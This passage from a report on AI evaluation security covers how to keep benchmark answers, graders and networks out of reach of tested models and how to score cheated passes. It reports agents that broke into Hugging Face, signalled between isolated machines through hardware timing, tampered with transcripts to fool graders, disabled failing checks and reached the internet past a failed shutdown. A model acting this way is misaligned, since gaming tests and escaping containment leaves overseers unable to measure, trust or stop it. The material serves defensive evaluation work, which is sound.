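Testers can also check a score by blocking a site suspected of leaking answers. Scale AI's researchers saw accuracy fall when they blocked Hugging Face. Such a fall is consistent with copying, but the site may also hold information that a model could use honestly. Blocking the same site for questions with no known leak would show how much of the fall comes from losing that information. Accuracy may not fall at all if the answers are also available on another site.

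A pass on a task that everyone thought unsolvable is another warning sign. If the ExploitGym designers' estimate of how many tasks are impossible is right, OpenAI's models have produced correct answers to at least 70 of those tasks. That would be a good reason to read the transcripts, but the estimate is rough, and a stronger model may solve a task that earlier ones could not.

In July, there may have been no surprising passes to detect. Most of the tasks discussed on the message board have, by OpenAI's count, never been answered correctly by any model. If that count includes the July runs, the agents stuck on those tasks never submitted the flags they had calculated, which they expected the grader to reject. An evaluator looking for surprising passes on those tasks would then have found none while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

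## Keeping answers where the tested model cannot reach them

Alarms and traps only help once a model has started looking for a way around the test. Evaluators can also leave it less to find by deciding beforehand where to keep each copy of an answer and what the model's machine can connect to. Many leaks so far began with an oversight, such as a file nobody deleted or a service with an unnecessary connection.

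### The answer key

A model doesn't need an answer list or hidden tests to do a task, so keeping them off its machine has almost no downside. Answers usually end up there by accident. The Cybench solution string that CAISI's agents could read was in a task configuration file, not in a file labelled as an answer. An evaluator can search each finished sandbox for every known answer before the test starts, but a text search finds only exact copies. It would miss a later version of a program that contains the fix but no answer string.

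Coding benchmarks have to run their hidden tests against the model's code, so evaluators should add the tests after the model has finished. SWE-bench Verified's scoring system restores the test files before grading, so the models that edited those files in CAISI's logs gained nothing. But restoring the tests does not prevent a model from changing the program just to pass them. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks without properly fixing the bug, in one case by disabling the check that had failed.

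If a task uses an old bug, the evaluator also has to remove every later version of the code, including those in its change history. Programmers rely on the earlier history, so deleting all of it would make the test less realistic. Removing files does not help if the model can download them again, as o3 did when it installed the newest release of the software it had to repair. A package store frozen at the date of the bug would have prevented that, but somebody has to build one for every date the benchmark needs.

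A hacking benchmark has to keep its flag in the environment, because retrieving the flag is the task. But it can generate a new flag for each run, so that a flag from one run is useless in any other. GPT-5 could copy a Cybench flag from a published walkthrough only because Cybench's flags never change. Generating new flags takes little effort, but a published attack on the same flaw will still work.

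A tested model may also be able to calculate the flag, depending on how the evaluator generates it. In July, agents could calculate ExploitGym's flags from what they described as a published default value, and OpenAI agrees that the answer was easy to work out from the benchmark's public code. Software can prevent this mistake by refusing to start until the evaluator has replaced the default. If the replacement is a secret value, anyone who learns it can still calculate every flag in the benchmark. Generating each flag at random avoids this risk, because a leaked flag doesn't reveal the others.

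The target must also prevent the model from getting the flag without a real attack. Wang and colleagues stripped the V8 test program of functions that would have made reading files trivial. In the Linux tasks, they stored the flag where even a process with administrator rights inside the model's restricted area cannot read it.

### The grader

If the grader runs inside the sandbox, a model may be able to read the answer or change the verdict. Moving the grader to a separate machine that receives only the submission makes both much harder. A similar separation protected CAISI's hacking tests. CAISI gave models a copy of the target's source code to study, and some edited their copy to make the program easier to attack. The edits had no effect because the real target ran on another server.

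A model may be able to break into the grader through any channel that sends it data. When an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs copied a hidden software library, it got in through the interface OpenAI had provided for comparing outputs. A grader that accepts one short string is much harder to attack than one that runs the model's code. Coding benchmarks have to run that code, so they should do so on a throwaway machine that holds only that task's tests, and record the result on another machine.

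The evaluator should also limit the number of attempts. If a grader replies immediately and accepts any number of submissions, a model can find a four-digit answer in at most 10,000 tries. A random 128-bit flag has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess. For short answers, the evaluator can allow only a few submissions or withhold the result until the run ends. This makes the test a little less realistic, because programmers and attackers normally find out whether something worked.

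### The network

The safest network rule is to block all outgoing connections except those a task needs. This would have stopped the successful lookups in CAISI's logs and Kimi K3's download from GitHub.

OpenAI's July test blocked direct access, but the sandboxes could still reach the software repository. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the restriction "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services".

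After the takeover in June, OpenAI had already tried to repair the repository by removing the login that all the agents shared, blocking the paths they had exploited and restricting the requests they could send. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed on 6 July, but agents got through on 8 July. Patching closes known holes, but a complicated service with its own internet connection may well have others.

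An evaluator can instead fill a package store in advance and then disconnect it from the internet. A model that takes over such a store gains no direct route to the outside. But the evaluator has to predict which packages the model will need. If one is missing, the model may fail a task it could have done, and the score will understate its ability.

Minor supporting services can also give a model a way to reach outside systems. On 20 September, a model at OpenAI was working on a training task that involved finding information about a person from clues in a blog. According to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese press report, the model had trouble with its searches and contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of address lookups. The task did not include testing the network's defences. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the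 Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Evaluators therefore need to test the shutdown before they rely on it.

Some tests are less useful without network access. AISI gave its agents internet access partly because a capable human attacker would have it. It says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

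OpenAI built a large store of saved web pages that models can search and browse offline instead of using the live web. Models still get much of the practice in finding information, but saved pages go out of date and may include copies of the benchmark's answers, so whoever builds the store has to check for them. Scores from saved pages also aren't directly comparable with scores from the live web, which matters for a test like BrowseComp.

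### Separating runs from one another

OpenAI's July agents ran in separate sandboxes but could all write to the same repository, so the sandboxes did not keep them apart. To separate runs, an evaluator has to make sure that no run can read what another writes. A read-only package store would have prevented the agents from exchanging messages through it, unless they had first broken into it.

Leftover files can be a security risk even when no two agents run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the repository and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting each run's files and replacing any exposed keys would have prevented this, but would have meant rebuilding shared systems more often.

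AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub, where later agents found them. AISI could not wipe GitHub as it would a sandbox, so it worked with GitHub to remove the material. Open internet access therefore makes it very hard to keep runs separate, even if nothing from earlier runs remains on the evaluator's own machines.

Runs may also share physical hardware. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes tests in which the company had its strongest models attack its new containment. In some, researchers put agents in separate virtual machines (software imitations of complete computers) on the same hardware. The agents had no network between them and no shared file they could write to, but they exchanged test messages by using the timing of the shared hardware as a signal.

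The agents did this because researchers asked them to. 机器之心 adds that most of the tests specified the direction of the channel or supplied the code for the messages. In another test, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest. The results show that such communication is possible, but they give little evidence of how often agents would try it on their own.

Most of these channels are slow. At a hypothetical rate of one bit per second, an agent could send a 128-bit flag in about two minutes, while a 10-kilobyte attack program would take about 22 hours. If every run has its own flag, a flag sent from one run is useless to an agent in another, which makes up for some weakness in the separation. Giving every agent its own physical machine would close most of these channels but would be very expensive for tens of thousands of runs.

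### Outside hosts that hold answers

Evaluators can't withdraw answers that are already public. Some of ExploitGym's Linux tasks come from a programme that publishes working attacks with detailed write-ups. For these tasks, only a closed network can keep the solution from the model during the test.

Hosts can restrict access to solution sets that are not yet widely available. This stops casual downloads, but it failed for Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA once other users uploaded unrestricted copies. It also slows researchers who want to check a published score.

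Limiting what a leaked credential can do may help more. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found in a public dataset in July all allowed uploads. They would have been much less useful if they had allowed only reading or had expired after a week. The break-in might still have happened, because the agents were also trying to open accounts of their own. Shorter lifetimes mean more work for users, whose programs stop running when a credential expires.

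A model may target a host on a guess that answers are stored there. In May, an agent searched Hugging Face because it guessed that its exercise came from there. In July, the agent that took over the CyberGym application on Modal looked there for a solution from an earlier run but found nothing helpful. Hosts of well-known benchmarks should therefore expect attacks even if they hold no solutions, and evaluators should warn a host before running hacking tests that use material it stores.

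### What evaluators have changed

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym from running and initially blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes. It also required every sandbox to use a small virtual machine, and later removed the software repository from that environment.

The August report describes more permanent controls. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, with one layer of network controls around the sandbox and an independent layer around the wider cluster of computers. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but they can use a store of saved web content. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company designed the controls so that compromising a single job or service would not be enough to give access to the internet.

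A second layer adds less protection if both layers can fail together. Suppose each has a 5% chance of containing a gap that a model can use. If the gaps are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 0.25%. A 1% chance of a shared mistake that opens both, such as one administrator account that controls them, would raise the total to about 1.25%. The virtual machines can also fail. In the October tests, OpenAI's models combined several flaws to get out of one and run code on the computer hosting it.

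The stricter rules have delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models were still waiting for the new environment. It also estimated that monitoring the models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

By late October, OpenAI had barred its frontier models from the live internet during training. Its 18 November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, presents sandboxing as the safeguard for the research stage, before a model reaches staff or the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that account, says that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If this works as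 described, it is a large improvement on the failed shutdown in September.

AISI no longer allows open internet access by default, and its staff must justify access for each test. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into the simulated networks it uses for hacking exercises. It hopes to keep most of the realism of those networks.

Anthropic has gone further. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. The cut covers all evaluations and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). That condition is hard to meet, so tests that need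 the live web could be on hold for a long time.

In CAISI's advice, which predates these incidents, Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and agreeing on what agents may use for each benchmark. The last recommendation applies to network access, because evaluators who allow different connections are in effect running different tests.

| Organisation | In place | Planned or unfinished when last described |
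|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No live internet in frontier training; virtual machines for high-risk code; halt orders that take effect within 35 seconds | Automatic shutdown for all severe alerts (August) |
| AISI | Justification for internet access; detailed network controls outside its hacking exercises | The same controls for hacking exercises; monitoring that can block actions during a run; extra checks that tasks are solvable |
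| Anthropic | No live web access in internal evaluations | Return of access once it can guarantee control |
| CAISI | Partly private version of CVE-Bench | Adoption of the repaired public CVE-Bench (2025) |

The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic rest on the companies' own descriptions.

### Secret answers and reproducible results

Hiding answers from models also hides them from other researchers. Outsiders can't rerun the test behind the 4.8% cheating rate CAISI reported on CVE-Bench, because CAISI's version includes private tasks. If CAISI published those tasks, outsiders could check the figure, but future models could find the answers.

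Hacking benchmarks can avoid much of this conflict because only the flag has to be secret, and only for one run. Wang and colleagues packaged ExploitGym in containers that give every evaluator the same environment, so another team can repeat the experiment with its own flags.

The original evaluator can also prove that nobody changed the flags after the run. Before the run, they publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each flag, a string that is easy to calculate from the flag but practically impossible to turn back into it. Afterwards, they publish the flags, and anyone can check that they match the fingerprints.

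Maths and web-research questions have the same answer every time, so publishing an answer exposes it permanently. An evaluator can publish some of the questions and keep comparable ones private. A much higher score on the public set would suggest a leak, but the comparison needs many questions. With 50 questions in each set and a model that passes about half of them, the gap would have to reach about 20 percentage points to be unlikely by chance. Each test can also expose the private questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs there.

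Evaluators can also leave the solutions unwritten. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in ExploitGym's lack of complete solutions, because solutions can't leak if nobody has written them. But without them the evaluator can't be sure every task is possible, and impossible tasks were one of the pressures behind the July intrusion. It seems better to keep a private, tested solution for each task, even though the evaluator then has to protect it.

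### Encrypted answers

Claude Opus 4.6 could decrypt BrowseComp's answers because the key was public. Keeping the key private would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide which researchers receive it, and any of them could expose the whole encrypted file by leaking the key.

A benchmark could publish fingerprints of its answers instead of encrypted text. The grader would calculate the fingerprint of each submission and compare it with the published one, so nobody would need a decryption key. This works for long random flags but not for short answers. A model could calculate the fingerprints of all 10,000 four-digit numbers in a fraction of a second and find the match. For a multiple-choice question, it would only need to try the listed options. Short answers therefore have to stay on the grader, with no public fingerprint.

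### When a model attacks the grader

Storing answers securely keeps a model from learning them, but the model can still pass if it can change the verdict. Hiding the flags better in July would have removed one shortcut and given the agents a stronger reason to attack the grader.

OpenAI's technical report describes attempts that better storage of the answers would not have prevented. Some agents tried to insert malicious code into the evaluator's container. In a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, an agent replaced a stored copy of a target's software with a version it controlled. If a target had started from that copy, the agent could have run commands on it without exploiting the assigned flaw. OpenAI found no evidence that any target started from it. On 19 July, an agent took over the connection points of a running task, which other agents were using.

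Defending against this means protecting the test equipment from changes as well as from reading. Evaluators can check the fingerprint of every piece of software before starting it and refuse to run anything that doesn't match. They can also save each submission and grade it again on a clean machine, which would show whether the first verdict was altered. Regrading won't catch a model that got the correct flag by taking over the target.

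Giving a grader more information can also make it harder to protect. An AI judge that reads the transcript has more evidence than a flag check that receives only a short string, but the transcript includes text that the tested model wrote. OpenAI saw agents print misleading output that seemed intended to deceive a grader. The evaluator can reduce the risk by running the judge and the flag check on separate machines, so that text that fools the judge can't also change the flag check's result.

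### A design for a 100-task hacking benchmark

An invented benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, each based on a flaw that the software's maintainers have since fixed. Half the tasks are public and half are private. The evaluator has a tested solution for every task and plans five attempts at each, or 500 runs in total.

Every run gets a new sandbox and a new target, each in its own virtual machine. The sandboxes and targets run on different physical computers, so an agent that escapes its sandbox isn't on a computer that holds the flags. The harness runs outside the sandbox, passes commands in and records the results, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model's servers.

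| Item | Where it is | Who or what can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, flawed code and its earlier history | Sandbox | Tested model; anyone, for public tasks |
| Private tasks before their run | Encrypted storage outside the test network | Evaluator's staff |
| Packages from a fixed date | Read-only store without internet access | Tested model |
| Flag, random and new for each run | Target and flag grader | Flag grader; tested model only if it breaks into the target |
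| Fingerprints of the 500 flags | Public web page | Anyone |
| Tested solutions | Encrypted storage outside the test network | Two named staff members; transcript judge after the run |
| Flag-grading program | Flag grader | Anyone can read the published code; only the evaluator can change it |
| Transcript | Log storage that only the harness can write to | Evaluator's reviewers and transcript judge |

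A control program outside the test network generates a 128-bit flag for each run and sends it to that run's target and to the grader. The sandbox can contact only its own target, the package store and a submission point that accepts one short string at a time. Two firewalls with separate administrators enforce this limit. The model can submit up to three strings and learns the result only when the run is over.

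When a run ends, the control program deletes both virtual machines and cancels every credential they used. It also compares the package store with a saved fingerprint to check whether an agent has changed it. If monitoring detects an attempt to reach any other address, the control program stops that run and alerts staff, who can stop all other runs. The evaluator should trigger this alarm on purpose before the first real run.

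Most of the extra work is preparation. Somebody has to write and test 100 solutions, build the package store and search everything for stray answers. They also have to replace the private half of the tasks from time to time, because developers' servers will have received them. This design doesn't work for tests that need the live web.

In July, a set-up like this would have made the calculated flags useless and blocked the agents' easiest route to the internet and to one another. But the flag grader would still have passed an agent that exploited an easier flaw, because the set-up would not have shown whether the agent used the assigned one.

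## Grading and reporting when a model may have cheated

Even a flag grader that no agent can reach will pass an agent that attacked the wrong flaw, and the evaluator has to decide how to score that pass. Deciding is easier if the evaluator has already confirmed that the task is solvable and told the model the rules.

### Before the run

To confirm that a task is solvable, someone has to carry out the intended solution in the exact set-up the model will get and check that the grader accepts it. The set-up matters because an attack that works on an ExploitGym target may fail once the evaluator switches on the usual security protections. The tester should also submit an empty answer and check that the grader rejects it.

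In ExploitGym, this check is possible for only some tasks, such as the Linux ones with published attacks. For most of the others, the best evidence is that some model has succeeded. Wang and colleagues count 239 tasks, or 27% of the benchmark, that at least one model in their experiments solved through the assigned flaw. OpenAI's models had produced a correct flag for 700 tasks, but not necessarily through the assigned flaw.

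It seems better to score the unconfirmed tasks separately than to drop them. The confirmed tasks, which earlier models solved, are probably easier, and a stronger model would soon pass nearly all of them. Failing an unconfirmed task wouldn't count against a model, and passing one would be a reason to read the transcript.

The prompt should give "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce", in CAISI's words. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench limited the model to the information provided, although CAISI had no objection to it downloading the target's source code. The prompt also left out the requirement to use the assigned flaw. The new prompt allows the download but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or attack code for it. It also warns that causing the required outcome without using the assigned flaw will count as a failure. CAISI's AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms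 after such changes.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that rules about valid solutions don't cover everything a model might do while looking for one. A hacking test also needs a rule that lists the machines the model may attack and requires it to treat every other system as real and off limits, even if it can reach one. Anthropic had instead told Claude that it was in a simulation.

The model also needs a way to report that a task is broken. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, giving GPT-5 the option to hand a faulty task to a human greatly reduced its cheating.

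A model may give up too early, as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done on ExploitGym. Evaluators can discourage this by counting a report that a task is broken as a failure if the task is known to be solvable. If they find that the task is broken, they can remove it from every model's score and record the report in favour of the model that made it. They can tell these cases apart only if they have checked whether the tasks are solvable.

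### Grading the answer and grading the route

Result grading checks only what the model submits, such as a flag or an edited program, while process grading also checks how the model got there. Result grading takes little effort, is consistent, and accepts valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Process grading can catch a copied answer, but the grader will make some mistakes.

The ExploitGym experiments show roughly how much those mistakes matter. Wang and colleagues tested their judges on 58 attacks, 28 of which had exploited an unrelated flaw. The judge running on Claude wrongly accepted two of those 28 (7%). This judge alone scored Claude Mythos Preview, which captured 226 flags and received credit for 157. At that error rate, about five of the 157 successes used the wrong flaw. Removing five successes would still leave Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5, which it led by 37 tasks,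 but an error of that size could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

Process grading takes less work if the judge reads only the transcripts of runs that pass the flag check, which for GPT-5.5 meant 210 transcripts instead of 898. But a failed run can also contain a break-in, as happened on AISI's unsolvable task, so the evaluator should at least search the failed runs for contact with systems outside the task.

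### The check that OpenAI's agents expected

Many of the July agents expected a judge to enforce ExploitGym's rule about the assigned flaw, but OpenAI's set-up had no judge. Some agents kept working for days after they had a flag that would have passed. OpenAI says they did this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The agents put much of this effort into deceiving the judge. METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it had were clearly interested in tampering with the transcripts. More than 15% of the assignments from one leading coordinator were about ways to tamper with transcripts. The agents eventually found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling an automated grader, not human readers.

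A flag check alone would have passed any agent that could calculate its flag, but a process check can give agents a reason to deceive the judge. If the agents had believed that the flag was enough, most of them would presumably have submitted it and stopped, and they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI ended up with the drawbacks of both approaches, because its agents had a motive to deceive a judge and the company had no verdict from a judge to correct the scores.

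The incident better supports putting the check out of the model's reach. Some agents realised that they could edit log files inside their own sandboxes, but one concluded that the files were "Not source of truth". METR guesses that a real judge would have read OpenAI's own copy of the transcript.

Storing the transcript elsewhere is not quite enough, because the agents' most advanced method changed the output before the transcript recorded it. Their setup steps remained visible, so a careful judge might have caught them. The evaluator could also record the traffic between the sandbox and the target. If the transcript shows an attack that the traffic record does not, someone should investigate.

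A model may attack even a well-protected grader, because it may have no information showing that the attack will fail. The July agents looked for the grader at Hugging Face, but it wasn't there. Evaluators should therefore keep the grader but reduce the incentive to attack it, by using solvable tasks and giving the model an acceptable way to stop.

### Four ways to score a cheated pass

In the earlier hypothetical example, a model passed 55 of 100 tasks. Suppose a reviewer finds that it solved 40 of them and cheated to pass the other 15. The evaluator can treat the 15 cheated passes in four ways.

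| Treatment | Calculation | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Void the runs and repeat them | (40 + 5) / 100, if five of the 15 repeats succeed honestly | 45% |
| Report two scores | Both of the first two | 40% solved, 55% passed |

Counting a pass that a model got by cheating as a pass makes sense only for readers who don't care how the model got the result, such as a programmer who just wants a bug fixed.

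Counting a run as a failure because the model may have cheated assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. That assumption can be badly wrong, as Claude Opus 4.8's results in Dreadnode's study showed.

Voiding a run avoids that assumption if the evaluator then repeats the run. If the evaluator drops the 15 runs instead, the score rises from 40% to 47% (40 out of 85), but only because the total has 15 fewer tasks. If the model mostly cheats on hard tasks, the remaining test is also easier than the original.

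Repeating a run without blocking the way the model cheated can also give a misleading score. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts, cheats in 50% and fails in 30%. An evaluator who repeats the task until there is a run without cheating will record a success 40% of the time, because 20 of every 50 runs without cheating succeed. That is a fair estimate if the model decides at random whether to cheat before it tries to solve the task. But if it cheats only after getting stuck, its true success rate is 20%, half the recorded figure.

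The evaluator should therefore close the route before repeating any tasks. Ideally, they would then repeat all 100, because repeating only the 15 gives the model a second chance on those tasks but not on the 45 it failed. If that costs too much, publishing both scores is the most honest alternative, since readers can see how much the result depends on the cheating.

CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare, and having a judge automatically mark them as failures when it is common. With one cheated pass instead of 15, the choice would hardly change the score, which would be 41% if the evaluator counted the run as a pass, 40% if they counted it as a failure and 40.4% if they dropped it.

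Another drawback of voiding is that a developer whose model cheats gets a clean repeat and loses almost nothing. Counting cheated passes as failures gives developers a reason to train the behaviour out. Publishing the number of voided runs preserves some of that incentive.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of suspected cheating greatly affected the result of an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published on 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

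An 11-hour time horizon refers to the human labour a model can replace, not to how long the model can work alone. METR (2026) explains this in a January note on the method's limitations, adding that models usually finish much faster than people do.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

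| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

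The curve that METR fits to the results helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. It can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *H* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is one half.

Suppose *b* is 1 and the evaluator has results only for eight-hour tasks. A model that passes 60% of them has a time horizon of 12 hours. At 90%, the time horizon is 72 hours, and at 97% it is about 259 hours. When the pass rate is high, reclassifying a few passes on long tasks can therefore change the estimate several-fold. The real calculation uses tasks of many lengths and estimates *b* from the data, but it has the same weakness.

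METR also had few long tasks. The January note warned that the original set of about 170 lacked tasks longer than two hours. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. By June, METR was using a newer set, but discarding Sol's cheating attempts still left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

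These conclusions are reasonable, but the evidence for them is weaker than a working measurement would have provided. The scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer, and cheating could have inflated them too. A trend is based on earlier models, so it would be a poor way to detect a model that was far more capable than the trend predicted.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks give METR more data where the old set had little, but they also give a model more time to find a shortcut.

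In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on its performance on a single task and on information from Anthropic. Using several kinds of evidence makes the conclusion depend less on how evaluators treat cheating, but more on what the developer chooses to share.

### When a lower score hides a danger

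METR's standard method gave the lowest of the three estimates. That is sensible for someone who wants to know which tasks the model can reliably do, but people making safety decisions need to know the most the model might be able to do. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it aimed to "upper bound" the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months. Counting every cheated pass as a failure lowers the estimate instead.

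Counting cheating as an ordinary failure is most misleading when the cheating involves a breach. Suppose two models each solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks legitimately. The first submits wrong answers to the remaining 60. The second submits wrong answers to 55, and on the last five it breaks out of its sandbox, enters the evaluator's servers and takes the answers. If breaches count as failures, both models score 40%, although the second has shown that it can defeat real defences and is willing to do so.

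Counting the breaches as passes would raise the second model's score to 45%, but a third model that copied five published walkthroughs would get the same score without showing any ability to break into anything. The scale measures success on test tasks, so a score can't show that a model got into a protected server.

The right score depends on the decision it will inform, as the ExploitGym results show. Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but exploited the assigned flaw 31% more often. Wang and colleagues use exploits of the assigned flaw as their main score, partly because this helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is. But they also call the attacks on other flaws "an important capability signal in its own right". The flag count matters more for judging the risk of misuse, because a real attacker can use any flaw that works.

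A report should therefore give separate findings on the model's skill at the task, how often it broke the rules, and any ability to break into systems that it demonstrated. In the invented example with 15 cheated passes, suppose that the model also tried and failed to cheat in another eight runs, and that in three of the cheated passes it entered the evaluator's storage server with a password it had found. The skill score is 40%, or 45% after repeats with the routes closed. The model tried to cheat in 23% of its runs. The report should also state that the model entered a protected server three times, because neither percentage shows this.

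For the third finding, a description is more useful than a rate, because a model that didn't break in may only have been held back by a better sandbox than one that did. The evaluator should explain what defences the model got past and what help it had, such as a leaked password or messages from other agents.

A low rate of rule-breaking is also ambiguous. In June, METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The reassurance weakened in July because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests in which Sol and the internal model attacked Hugging Face.

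Reporting three separate findings is better than reporting a single combined score, in which a good result on ordinary tasks could cancel out a break-in. The drawback is that a company can put the most flattering finding in its headline. The worst of the three findings should determine the precautions for releasing or testing a model. A confirmed breach of a protected system should lead to a safety review even if the model failed every task.

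### What to publish with the score

Readers first need to know what the model could connect to. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear rule. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it allows package installation and a short list of sites. A report should also describe any connection that was open by mistake.

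Readers can learn little from the number of cheated passes unless they know how many transcripts the evaluator checked, whether people or models read them, and how many known cases of cheating the method missed in testing. Hamin and Edelman set a useful example by giving the share of runs with a cheated pass for each benchmark and labelling each figure a lower bound.

Published transcripts let others check the result later. SWE-bench hosts transcripts for the entries on its leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could read a project's future changes, they could assess how much this had affected the rankings. Transcripts of hacking are harder to release because they may contain working attacks or stolen credentials. An evaluator can publish a safe selection and let trusted reviewers see the rest.

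Readers should also know who could change the report. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the Sol evaluation. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked findings that relied on non-public information. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.2.

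If a test affects outsiders, the evaluator has to tell them immediately, without waiting to publish a score. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the intrusion, and told the public a day later. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also discloses the agents' failed attacks. Published results should include failed attacks too, because a system's owner may want to check whether they really failed.

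For the invented test, a complete disclosure could fit in a short table.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 100, each with a solution that staff tested in the same set-up |
| Instructions | Full text published, including the permitted targets and how to report a broken task |
| Network access | Package store only by design; a code-hosting site was also reachable by mistake |
| Review | An AI judge read all 100 transcripts; staff checked every case it flagged; it had caught 18 of 20 known cases in testing |
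| Skill | 40% solved; 55% passed |
| Cheating found | Attempts in 23 runs, of which 15 passed (lower bounds) |
| Intrusion | Evaluator's storage server entered in three runs with a password left in a file |
| Runs voided | 15, repeated after staff closed both routes; five solved, for a revised score of 45% |
| Outsiders | One failed login attempt at the code-hosting site; owner notified the same day |
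| Control over the report | Developer could remove confidential details but not change conclusions |
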